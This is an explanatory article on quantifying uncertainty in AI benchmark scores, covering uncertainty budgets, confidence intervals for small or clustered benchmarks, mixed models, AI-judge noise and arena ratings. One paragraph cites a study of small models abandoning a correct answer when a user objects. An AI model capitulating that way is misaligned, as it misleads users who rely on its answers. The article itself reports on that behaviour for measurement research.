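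After the model responds, a program finds the answer in the text and marks it. *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a benchmark where the correct answer was "$5" and the grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". If an AI judge does the marking instead, the choice of judge can also shift the score.

Software has a much larger effect on tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. An agent runs inside a scaffold, a program that supplies its tools and instructions. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a customer-service test, differed by 23 percentage points between its own programming interface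 and a standard one. Because these effects are so large, it makes more sense to name the software in the definition of the measurand than to treat it as noise. Technical problems can also change the set of items. OpenAI ran only 477 of the SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, and the 23 missing problems leave 4.6 percentage points of the full score undetermined.

Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the biggest source of variance in evaluation results, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. It ran several of these models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs each, and every model's scores differed between providers. Some providers returned empty or shortened responses, and one never received the setting for how much the model should reason. Epoch AI counted requests that kept failing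 as wrong answers, which it normally avoids in its published scores, so the experiment probably overstates the effect on a careful evaluation. An evaluator can also find and fix many of these mistakes. JCGM does not intend uncertainty to cover blunders, so someone who discovers shortened answers should rerun those items rather than widen the error bar.

The numerical format used to run a model can also change its answers. Computers can store each number in a model in 32 bits or, to save memory and time, in 16. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, compared these formats in an experiment on whether small open models give up a correct answer when a user objects. The verdict matched that of 32-bit arithmetic in 88.4% of cases with bfloat16 and 89.6% with float16, two common 16-bit formats. A benchmark score can shift by less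 than the share of marks that change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 23 of 198 marks changed, 12 for the worse and 11 for the better, the score would fall by half a percentage point.

Wrong answer keys are harder to notice, because the same errors recur on every run. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for them in the pattern of models' answers. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound item, so the method flags items that strong models tend to miss, and human experts then check them. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged items had flaws. The method assumes that a benchmark tests a single ability, so it may also flag a sound item that calls for a different skill.

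About 5% of the items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. When researchers revised the benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place. If models score within a few points of one another, a small share of bad items can reorder them. An evaluator who finds a wrong answer in the answer key should correct it and rescore the models' responses. The uncertainty reported with the score then needs to cover only the errors that may remain.

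### Sorting the sources into Type A and Type B

The same source can be Type A in one evaluation and Type B in another, as with the disagreement between the traveller's two scales. The table shows the usual type for each source.

| What can shift the score | How to find the size of the effect | Usual type |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Spread of marks across the items | A |
| Run-to-run variation | Repeated runs, analysed item by item | A |
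| Prompt wording | Spread of average scores across several reasonable prompts | A |
| Answer extraction | Marking a sample of responses by hand | A |
| Scaffold, provider or arithmetic format, if the definition leaves it open | Runs with several alternatives, or published comparisons if these cost too much | A or B |
| Undiscovered errors in the answer key | Judgement, based on an audit of some items | B |

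A Type B judgement often starts as a limit, and JCGM explains how to convert it to a standard uncertainty. If the effect could be anywhere between −a and +a, and no value in that range is more plausible than another, the standard uncertainty is a/√3. Suppose an evaluator audits some items and believes that undiscovered errors in the answer key could move the score by at most 1.7 points (three to four items) either way. The standard uncertainty is then 1.7/√3 ≈ 1.0 point. JCGM says such a judgement can be as reliable as a Type A evaluation, especially one based on few observations.

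### Combining the contributions

The GUM's rule for combining uncertainties is the law of propagation of uncertainty. If a result y depends on independent inputs with standard uncertainties u₁, u₂ and so on, then

u(y)² = (c₁u₁)² + (c₂u₂)² + …

Each c is a sensitivity coefficient, the rate at which y changes with its input. For a benchmark, the result is the observed score plus a correction for the prompt and a correction for the answer key. Each correction is uncertain, even if its best estimate is zero. A one-point change in any of these inputs changes the result by one point, so every c equals 1. The law then reduces to the plain sum of squares used for the suitcase. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) gives this form.

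Suppose an evaluator wants to know the generalized accuracy, under any reasonable prompt, of the model that scored 87.37%. That score comes from one run with one prompt. In earlier tests of the model with several prompts, the standard deviation between prompts was 1.5 points.

| Contribution | Type | Standard uncertainty (points) | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items and noise of a single run | A | 2.4 | 5.76 |
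| Prompt format | A | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Undiscovered errors in the answer key | B | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Combined | | 3.0 | 9.01 |

With k = 2, the expanded uncertainty is 6 points, so the interval runs from about 81% to 93%. The budget also helps the evaluator decide what to improve. Eliminating uncertainty about the answer key would reduce the combined uncertainty only from 3.0 to 2.8 points, while quadrupling the number of items would reduce it to 2.2.

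Leaving the prompt's contribution out of a 95% interval does more harm on a larger benchmark. With 198 items, intervals that ignore the 1.5 points from the prompt would contain the true value about 90% of the time, even if the answer key were perfect. With 19,800 items, the contribution from items and the run shrinks to 0.24 points, which makes the intervals ten times narrower. The prompt still contributes 1.5 points, so only about a quarter of the intervals would contain the true value.

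Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analyzed data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. As the amount of data grew, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often, while intervals that also accounted for variation from sources such as prompt phrasing and the choice of AI judge still contained it 95% of the time. Messing also used estimates of each source's variation to allocate a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, which roughly halved the estimation error.

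The sum of squares is wrong if two inputs share an error. The law then needs an extra term for each such pair,

2c₁c₂u₁u₂r₁₂

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two inputs, from −1 to +1. In JCGM's example, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. An error in the standard affects all ten in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total resistance is 1 ohm. Treating the errors as independent would give only 0.32 ohm. The same problem arises when an evaluator averages ten benchmark scores that all depend on the same answer-extraction program. If the program contributes 1 point of uncertainty to every score, with a correlation of +1, it also contributes 1 point to the average. One remedy is to give the shared source its own row in the budget.

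JCGM also warns against counting a source twice. In the worked budget, the 2.4 points already include run-to-run noise, because the marks come from a single run. If the evaluator repeats the benchmark, finds a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.7 points and adds it as another row, the total becomes 3.4 points instead of 3.0. The prompt row can also double-count this noise. If the evaluator tries each prompt only once, the spread of scores includes run-to-run noise, and a true prompt effect of 1.5 points will look like about 2.3. The evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the variance of the run-to-run noise from the variance of the scores.

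### A test that does not measure the ability it names

An uncertainty budget cannot account for testing the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. An evaluator can find out how far a new prompt moves a score by comparing scores with and without it. But nobody has an independent value for a model's "reasoning" to compare with its score on a reasoning test, so an evaluator cannot say that the test is wrong by, for example, three points.

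In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are less certain than their decimals suggest, because two reviewers who separately assessed 46 of the papers agreed only moderately (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

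A benchmark's labels can also be a poor guide to what it measures. GPQA-Diamond's question writers rated each question's difficulty, but NIST found that these ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

One way to address the problem of validity is to define narrowly what the score measures. "The share of GSM8K problems that this model answers correctly with this prompt" is a definite quantity, even without an agreed definition of reasoning. Bean and colleagues' assessment of GSM8K supports this approach. They consider the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics and ask for greater clarity only where people interpret the score as a measure of "logical reasoning". Anyone making that wider claim needs separate evidence, however small the score's error bar.

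A narrow definition works better for benchmark accuracy than for generalized accuracy. Models do significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the original questions, or close copies, were in their training data. A developer could therefore measure a model's accuracy on GSM8K correctly and still overestimate how well it solves similar problems. Evaluators can estimate this bias in percentage points by testing the model on new problems of the same kind, which they can't do for a dispute over the meaning of "reasoning".

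## Calculating the error bar on a right-or-wrong benchmark

Once an evaluator has decided which quantity a score estimates, calculating the error bar is mostly arithmetic. The formulas are much older than language models, and Miller (2024) collected them in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for people who test such models. Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, observed that the industry habit was to print the highest score in bold without necessarily checking whether the lead was more than noise. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a later review of the research, calls the adoption of such statistical methods uneven.

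Miller treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, so the error bar applies to accuracy on that whole population.

### Checking a score against the number of items

In one run of a 198-item benchmark, the score moves in steps of 1/198, or about 0.5 percentage points, so most percentages with one decimal are impossible. For example, a single run in which all 198 items counted cannot produce 87.1%, because 172 correct answers make 86.9% and 173 make 87.4%. A reported score of 87.1% could still be legitimate. It could be an average of four runs, which moves in steps of about 0.13 points, since 690 correct answers out of 792 make 87.1%. It could also come from a single run in which technical faults removed four items, since 169 out of 194 also makes 87.1%. In either case, readers need to know about the extra runs or the missing items, and the developer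 has not told them.

The same check works on Miller's paper, which gives two fictional models scores of 83.6% and 86.7% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The nearest scores that a single run can produce are 83.5% and 86.6%. The check stops working when the gap between possible scores is no larger than one unit in the last printed digit. With 1,000 items, for example, every score with one decimal is possible. Readers don't need the check if the developer prints the count, as in 173/198.

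### The standard error of a proportion

Suppose a model answers a randomly chosen item correctly with probability p. Its mark is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average mark is p. A correct answer is 1 − p above that average, and a wrong one is p below it. The variance is the average of the squared distances:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the marks are independent, their variances add up, and the total of n marks has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is this total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the score, known as its standard error:

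SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The evaluator doesn't know p, so they use the observed score instead. For 173 correct answers out of 198, the standard error is √(0.874 × 0.126/198) = 0.0236, or 2.4 percentage points. In the GUM's terms, this is a standard uncertainty from a Type A evaluation. Miller multiplies it by 1.96 to get a 95% confidence interval of ± 4.6 points, and the GUM's factor of k = 2 gives ± 4.7. Either way, the interval runs from about 83% to 92%.

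The factor of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent marks roughly follows a bell curve, even when each mark is either zero or one.

For a given number of items, the standard error is largest at a score of 50%. With 198 items, it is 3.6 points at that score. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items. At an accuracy of 87%, an evaluator would need about 4,300 items for a 95% margin of one point either way.

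When a benchmark gives partial credit, the evaluator calculates the standard deviation of the marks directly and divides it by √n. Miller found that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula for fractional marks too, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

### What repeated runs can reduce

If the model answers every item K times, the evaluator first averages the K marks for each item. The standard error of the overall score is then

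SE = √((variance between items + average variance within an item/K)/n)

More runs reduce only the part of the variance that is divided by K. How much this helps depends on how the model's success rate varies from item to item. In Miller's example, the rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and run-to-run variation accounts for two thirds of the single-run variance. Under the U-shaped curve that Wang fitted to real models, it accounts for half.

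| Runs per item | Standard error compared with one run, evenly spread success rates | Standard error compared with one run, U-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 87% |
| 4 | 71% | 79% |
| 6 | 67% | 76% |
| Unlimited | 58% | 71% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few runs. An evaluator with a fixed budget who wants to estimate generalized accuracy should usually spend the rest of it on new items, if any are available.

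The evaluator must average the marks for each item before calculating the standard error. Four runs of 198 items produce 792 marks, and putting n = 792 into the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.2 points. Under the U-shaped curve, the correct figure is 1.9, because four answers to the same question provide much less information about other questions than answers to four different questions would. For benchmark accuracy, the formula includes only the variance within items, which takes at least two runs to estimate.

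Miller also describes a way to eliminate run-to-run noise. If a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, the evaluator can use the probability the model assigned to the correct option as the score. This doesn't work when the model reasons before it answers, as it usually must on hard questions.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature instead, because this can turn run-to-run noise into variance between items, as happened on the coding benchmark CRUXEval. In one of Miller's examples, a model's success rates on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At zero temperature, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each item right either every time or never. The variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which was the total variance of a single run at the original temperature. The error bar for one run therefore stays the same, and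 more runs can no longer shrink it. In a second example, the change also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, so the evaluator measures a different quantity.

### Small benchmarks and scores near 0% or 100%

The simple formula fails when a model gets everything right. The observed p is 1, so the standard error is zero and the interval is 100% ± 0, even if the test had only 20 items. A model with a true accuracy of 98% has a 13% chance of a perfect score on a 100-item test, so the formula's "95%" interval for that model on that test misses the true value at least 13% of the time.

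Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT is the central limit theorem), measured how often such failures occur. They drew true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%, simulated 200 tests for each one at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how many intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals missed it 7.5% of the time instead of the expected 5%. The shortfall was worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed marks thousands of times, also contained the true accuracy too rarely.

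Two other intervals did well in the simulation. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, fixes the weak step in the simple formula, which is using the observed score to calculate the standard error. For each possible true accuracy p, it asks whether the observed score s would lie within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p itself. The interval contains every p that passes. Finding its ends means solving a quadratic equation, and the solution, with z = 1.96, is

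(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The middle of this interval is slightly closer to 50% than the observed score is, and the interval always stays between 0% and 100%.

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each accuracy was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a flat prior, which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After c correct answers out of n, the plausibility of each accuracy follows the Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. Given this prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of being in the interval.

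| Correct answers | Simple formula | Wilson | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 of 198 | 83% to 92% | 82% to 91% | 82% to 91% |
| 61 of 100 | 51% to 71% | 51% to 70% | 51% to 70% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

For 173 out of 198, changing the method moves each end of the interval by less than a percentage point, so Miller's formula is adequate there. For 20 out of 20, the formula is useless. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no number of items above which it becomes safe, because that depends on the circumstances. They argue that the better intervals are just as easy to calculate and do no worse on large tests. SciPy, a free Python library, gives the Wilson interval in one line:

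`binomtest(173, 198).proportion_ci(0.95, "wilson")`

Their simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian interval, because they drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the interval uses as its prior. A Bayesian interval then contains the true value at the stated rate by construction. They also tried cases where the models were mostly good or mostly bad, and the Bayesian interval generally did no worse than the simple formula. The Wilson interval needs no prior, which makes it easier to defend to a sceptical reader. Neither interval, in the form given here, applies to marks averaged over several runs, because those marks are no longer zeros and ones.

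### Items that come in groups

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid. The benchmarking firm scored ten episodes of each of ten tasks, such as playing a melody on a toy piano and loading a dishwasher. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 61 successes in 100 episodes. Its headline score of 71.0 is higher because it includes partial credit. For the success rate, the simple standard error is 4.9 points, and the Wilson interval runs from 51% to 70%.

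Both calculations treat the 100 episodes as independent, although a robot that can play one melody can probably play the next. If each group has m items and any two marks in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the correlation within each task is 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard error grows by a factor of √3.7, from 4.9 to 9.4 points, so the 100 episodes are only as informative as 27 independent ones.

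An evaluator who has the marks doesn't need to assume a correlation. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. For each group, the evaluator subtracts the overall average score from every mark and adds up the differences. The evaluator then squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum and divides by the number of items. When the marks in a group tend to agree, the differences accumulate instead of cancelling, so the group's squared total is large.

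Artificial Analysis's summary of the results is enough to set a lower limit on the clustered standard error. Astra averaged 6.1 successes per task. It succeeded in all ten episodes of three tasks and in none of the laundry task, where no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Those four tasks contribute 3 × 3.9² + 6.1² = 82.8 to the sum of squares. The other six tasks share 31 successes and add at least 6.1, however the successes are divided. The clustered standard error is therefore at least √88.9/100, or 9.4 points, the same as under the assumed correlation. With k = 2, the interval runs from about 42% to 80%. Even this is probably too narrow, because ten groups are too few to estimate the spread between groups well. The usual correction replaces 2 with 2.26, which widens the margin to 21 points.

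This wide interval estimates how Astra would do on other household and light industrial tasks. An interval for these ten tasks alone should leave out the differences between tasks, as with benchmark accuracy. Because four of the tasks had the same result in every episode, the standard error for new episodes of the same ten tasks is at most about 4 points, so the simple formula's 4.9 is wrong for this purpose too.

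Even the 4-point error bar leaves out variation from the practice stage. Before the scored episodes, each model practised every task five times and wrote notes and code for itself. All ten scored episodes then started from copies of the same files, so a mistake in the notes could spoil all ten. Only repeating the practice stage would show how much the result varies from one practice run to another.

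Miller measured the effect of grouping with Anthropic's models on three question-and-answer benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What forms a group | Standard error, groups ignored (points) | Clustered standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about the same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | Questions about the same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | One mathematics problem in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

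The MGSM figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem, so 0.3 was a reasonable guess for a set of similar episodes. But the effect is small on RACE-H and threefold on DROP, so no single correction suits every benchmark. Large benchmarks can have this problem too. DROP has more than 9,000 questions, and its simple error bar is the most misleading of the three.

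When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped items, intervals based on the clustered standard error contained the true accuracy too rarely, a problem the simple standard error also has. The only method that worked at every test size was a Bayesian one that gives each group its own success rate. It assumes that these rates vary around the model's overall accuracy, and it estimates that accuracy and the amount of variation together.

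### Mixed models

In their NIST report, Keller and colleagues also build the structure of the data into the calculation from the start, using generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs). These are established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. "Model" here means a set of equations fitted to the marks, not a language model.

A GLMM for right-or-wrong marks first converts probabilities into log-odds, also called logits:

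logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

A probability of 50% becomes log-odds of 0, 87% becomes about 1.9 and 99% becomes about 4.6. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so adding effects together never gives a probability below 0% or above 100%.

In the simplest version, the log-odds that a language model answers an item correctly are the difference between two numbers:

logit(p) = ability of the language model − difficulty of the item

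A language model with an ability of 1.9 has an 87% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 25% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3. Examiners have long used such equations to put students and exam questions on one scale, and *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) applies them to language models.

The next step makes the model "mixed". The evaluator assumes that the difficulties of the 198 items are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, rather than 198 unrelated numbers, and estimates the curve's width. Statisticians call this a random effect. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* gives an example from defence testing, where equipment performs differently from day to day. If testers treat the days of a trial as random draws, they can generalize to days when they did no testing.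 Similarly, an evaluator can generalize to new benchmark items by treating them as further draws from the same curve.

Generalized accuracy is then the average predicted probability over the whole curve, which differs from the probability for an average item. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, the language model with an ability of 1.9 has an 87% chance of answering an average item correctly but an overall accuracy of about 76%, because hard items lower the average more than easy ones can raise it.

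Each group gets its own random effect. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which evaluates models in many languages, includes a random effect for each language and each item. For the robot test, an evaluator would add one for each task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a statistical model to 29,923 results from 54 language models, with terms for the benchmark, the task, the scaffold and some of their combinations. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed HiBayES, a Bayesian framework for data with several such levels.

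Keller and colleagues ran their 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). On GPQA-Diamond, the simple formula gave the widest intervals for generalized accuracy, averaging several runs per item gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest. The three methods gave similar estimates of the accuracy itself.

The fitted equations also provide information that an average doesn't. The language models scored roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were less consistent when they answered the same logic question again, so extra runs would reduce the uncertainty more on that task. More of the variation on the table problems was between questions, so that task has a greater need for new questions.

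The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and they are spuriously precise if one of those assumptions is badly wrong. A simple average works whatever the distribution of difficulty, but a GLMM usually assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale. This is plausible, because a wide bell curve on that scale produces a U-shaped spread of success rates, much like the one Wang found. The simplest version also assumes that an item is equally difficult for every language model. That assumption fails if one model saw some of the answers in training, because the other models' results are then a misleading guide to how hard those items were for it.

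Keller and colleagues limit their claim to well-specified GLMMs, and note that the method provides some ways to check the specification. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports that its first mixed model was misspecified because it had the wrong random effects. It also shows that a single model with random effects reproduces Miller's formulas for grouped items and for paired comparisons of two language models.

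Some statisticians think evaluators should start with such models. The slides for the talk *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* call Miller's paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", because generalized linear models have existed for half a century and solve nearly every version of the problem. This criticism is fair for a laboratory with a statistician and scores from many language models, but less helpful to a developer whose only data are 173 correct answers from one run of one model. With a single score per item, a GLMM cannot distinguish hard items from unlucky answers, so the developer would do better to report the Wilson interval.

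## Scores from AI judges, pairwise ratings and combined indices

Many tasks, such as writing a summary or a letter of complaint, have no answer key, so evaluators often ask an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, to rate each answer on a scale such as 0 to 5. The judge adds an error that the formulas for right-or-wrong marks don't include.

### Why more items don't remove a judge's error

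Suppose a judge compares two systems, each a model with a particular prompt configuration. If the judge marks half a point lower than most others, both scores fall equally and the difference between them stays the same. But if it also tends to reward bullet points, and system A uses more of them than system B, system A has an advantage on every item, and grading a thousand more items wouldn't remove it.

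Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, separates these effects by writing each grade as a sum:

grade = mean + system + item + judge + system×item + system×judge + item×judge + system×item×judge + run-to-run noise

The "judge" term is general strictness. The "system×judge" term is how much a judge favours one system beyond that system's general quality. When two systems answer the same items and face the same judges, the item, judge and item×judge terms cancel out of the comparison. The error variance that remains in each system's average grade is

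σ²(error) = σ²(si)/nᵢ + σ²(sj)/nⱼ + σ²(sij)/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²(e)/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

where s, i and j stand for system, item and judge, e stands for run-to-run noise, and nᵢ, nⱼ and nᵣ are the numbers of items, judges and runs. More items shrink every term except σ²(sj)/nⱼ, which only more judges can shrink.

The difference between two systems' scores has twice this variance. The minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap distinguishable from noise, is therefore 1.96√(2σ²(error)) at 95% confidence. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, Anand's results imply a σ²(sj) of about 0.029 and a total of about 0.67 for the other three variances. The table shows the minimum detectable differences calculated from those values.

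| Judges | Items | Grades per system | Minimum detectable difference (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.48 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.47 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 0.43 |

Three judges with 30 items each can detect a smaller difference than one judge with unlimited items.

Anand also calculates a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in systems' average grades that comes from real differences between the systems:

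reliability = σ²(s)/(σ²(s) + σ²(error))

By convention, a coefficient of 0.8 is good enough. With one judge, adding items cannot raise the coefficient above σ²(s)/(σ²(s) + σ²(sj)), a limit Anand calls the ceiling.

### Measured noise and published gains

Anand collected about 350,000 judgments to measure these variances. Up to nine AI judges graded 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) on three public benchmarks: MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. The judges used the same 0–5 rubric throughout and graded each answer three times. Anand selected the items in a fourth set because systems' grades differed widely on them.

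The repeated grades were meant to measure noise, but the service that passed requests to the judges had stored earlier replies and returned an identical copy for 99.8% of the repeats. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

With one judge, one run and each benchmark's usual number of items, the minimum detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Anand then converted 60 claimed improvements on judged benchmarks, from an audit of 628 papers, to the same scale. The median improvement was 0.28 points.

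Most of those papers used benchmarks whose noise Anand had not measured, so the comparison is only rough. Seventeen of the claimed improvements were on MT-Bench itself, and all were below its minimum of 0.54. One judge grading 80 items once could not have established these improvements, though they may have been real.

Anand found that resampling only the items, as a careful researcher might, gives error margins 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow because it leaves out disagreement between judges. Readers of the papers would therefore not have seen the full uncertainty from an ordinary error bar.

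### Current judges and better rubrics

The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of a model already on the panel. Anand considers the other six more representative of a panel someone would choose today. Those six disagreed less about the systems, which raised every ceiling.

| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 items: nine-judge estimate | Six-judge estimate |
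|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

Anand concludes that a single current judge can't reach 0.8 on MT-Bench with any number of items. The estimated ceiling is 0.798, so this conclusion depends on the third decimal. The 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, which is too uncertain to tell whether the ceiling is above or below 0.8.

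The minimum detectable differences above also come from the nine-judge panel. If current judges reduced only the system×judge variance, the minimum detectable difference for MT-Bench's 80 items would fall from 0.54 to about 0.4. The median of the 17 published MT-Bench gains, 0.17, would still be well below that.

A better rubric also helps, at no extra cost per grade. Replacing the general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers (which exist for some questions) raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data and cut the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 from 18 to 3. The minimum detectable difference improved much less, from 0.61 to 0.56 on the 0–5 scale. Reliability can rise because systems' grades spread further apart, even when the error in each grade hardly changes.

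### Asking which answer is better

Judges can also compare two answers instead of grading each one. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline model on 24 items, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The ceiling rose to 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000), so one judge is enough by this measure.

The result is less reassuring for systems of similar quality. The ceiling depends on how much judges disagree relative to the spread between systems, and these systems won between 10% and 87% of their comparisons. Anand's estimate of the system×judge variance is 0.0011, which gives a minimum detectable difference of 1.96√(2 × 0.0011) = 0.092. So with one judge, a gap in win rate smaller than about 9 percentage points would be undetectable however many items were used.

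The paper's figures suggest that the remaining noise comes from the judges, although Anand attributes it to the small number of items. With one judge, the minimum detectable difference is 10.1 points at 500 items and 9.8 at 805. Adding a second judge reduces those figures to 7.5 and 7.1. The median gain in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, and 70% of the gains were too small for one judge to detect. The detection limits are rough because the estimate of judges' disagreement comes from only four judges and 11 systems with complete data.

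Pairwise comparison also introduces a bias toward the answer shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The advantage varied by system and reached 25 points for one of them, so subtracting the same correction from every system's score would not remove it. Evaluators can largely cancel the bias by showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results.

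### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Reliability measures whether judges would rank the systems the same way again, not whether the ranking is correct. Anand tested this on SummEval, a set of summaries rated by human experts. Using nine judges and 50 items instead of one judge and 10 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with the experts' ranking, where 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

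How well an AI judge agrees with people depends heavily on the task. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human markers. The models ranked exam answers much as people did (a correlation above 0.6) and agreed with them more closely on scientific plots (above 0.83), but on essays the correlation was near zero.

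Showing the models sample essays with marks brought their average mark close to the human average but did not improve their ranking of the scripts. An evaluator who checked only the averages would have thought the models were marking well. With 55 scripts, a correlation near zero has a 95% margin of about 0.27 either way, so weak agreement is still possible.

Switching to human judges does not easily solve the problem. On SummEval, Anand compared raters' disagreement about systems with the real variance between those systems. The ratio of disagreement to real variance was 0.07 to 0.13 for AI judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers.

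### Arena ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, shows visitors two anonymous answers and asks which is better. It converts the votes into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess, where the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 100 to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. A model rated 10 points above another is expected to win 51.4% of the time. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points. If two models met only each other and no votes were ties, it would take about 4,600 votes to estimate the difference between their ratings with a 95% margin of error of 10 points. In practice, each model faces many opponents, and a program estimates all the ratings together.

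The usual interval around a rating accounts for chance variation in which votes are collected. It shrinks as votes accumulate, but it doesn't account for who votes, what they ask or how much they like long or neatly formatted answers. If a change of formatting alone won a model 3 more votes in every 100, its rating would rise by about 21 points. With 18,500 votes, the margin would be only 5 points, so the gain would look like a real improvement in the answers. Messing's results for Chatbot Arena fit this pattern.

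The calculation also assumes that one number can describe each model. Suppose model A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, perhaps because voters bring different questions to different pairs. No set of three ratings can reproduce those results, however many votes are collected.

According to the software vendor Improvado, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on LMArena's leaderboard for agents, though the error bars overlapped. It tied with GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index and ranked below Astra on Epoch AI's. Such rankings differ partly because the indices measure different things, and the error bars on a single leaderboard don't account for that.

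### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an equation like the one for ability and difficulty in mixed models, applied to whole benchmarks instead of items:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. A Bayesian calculation estimates all three together. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150.

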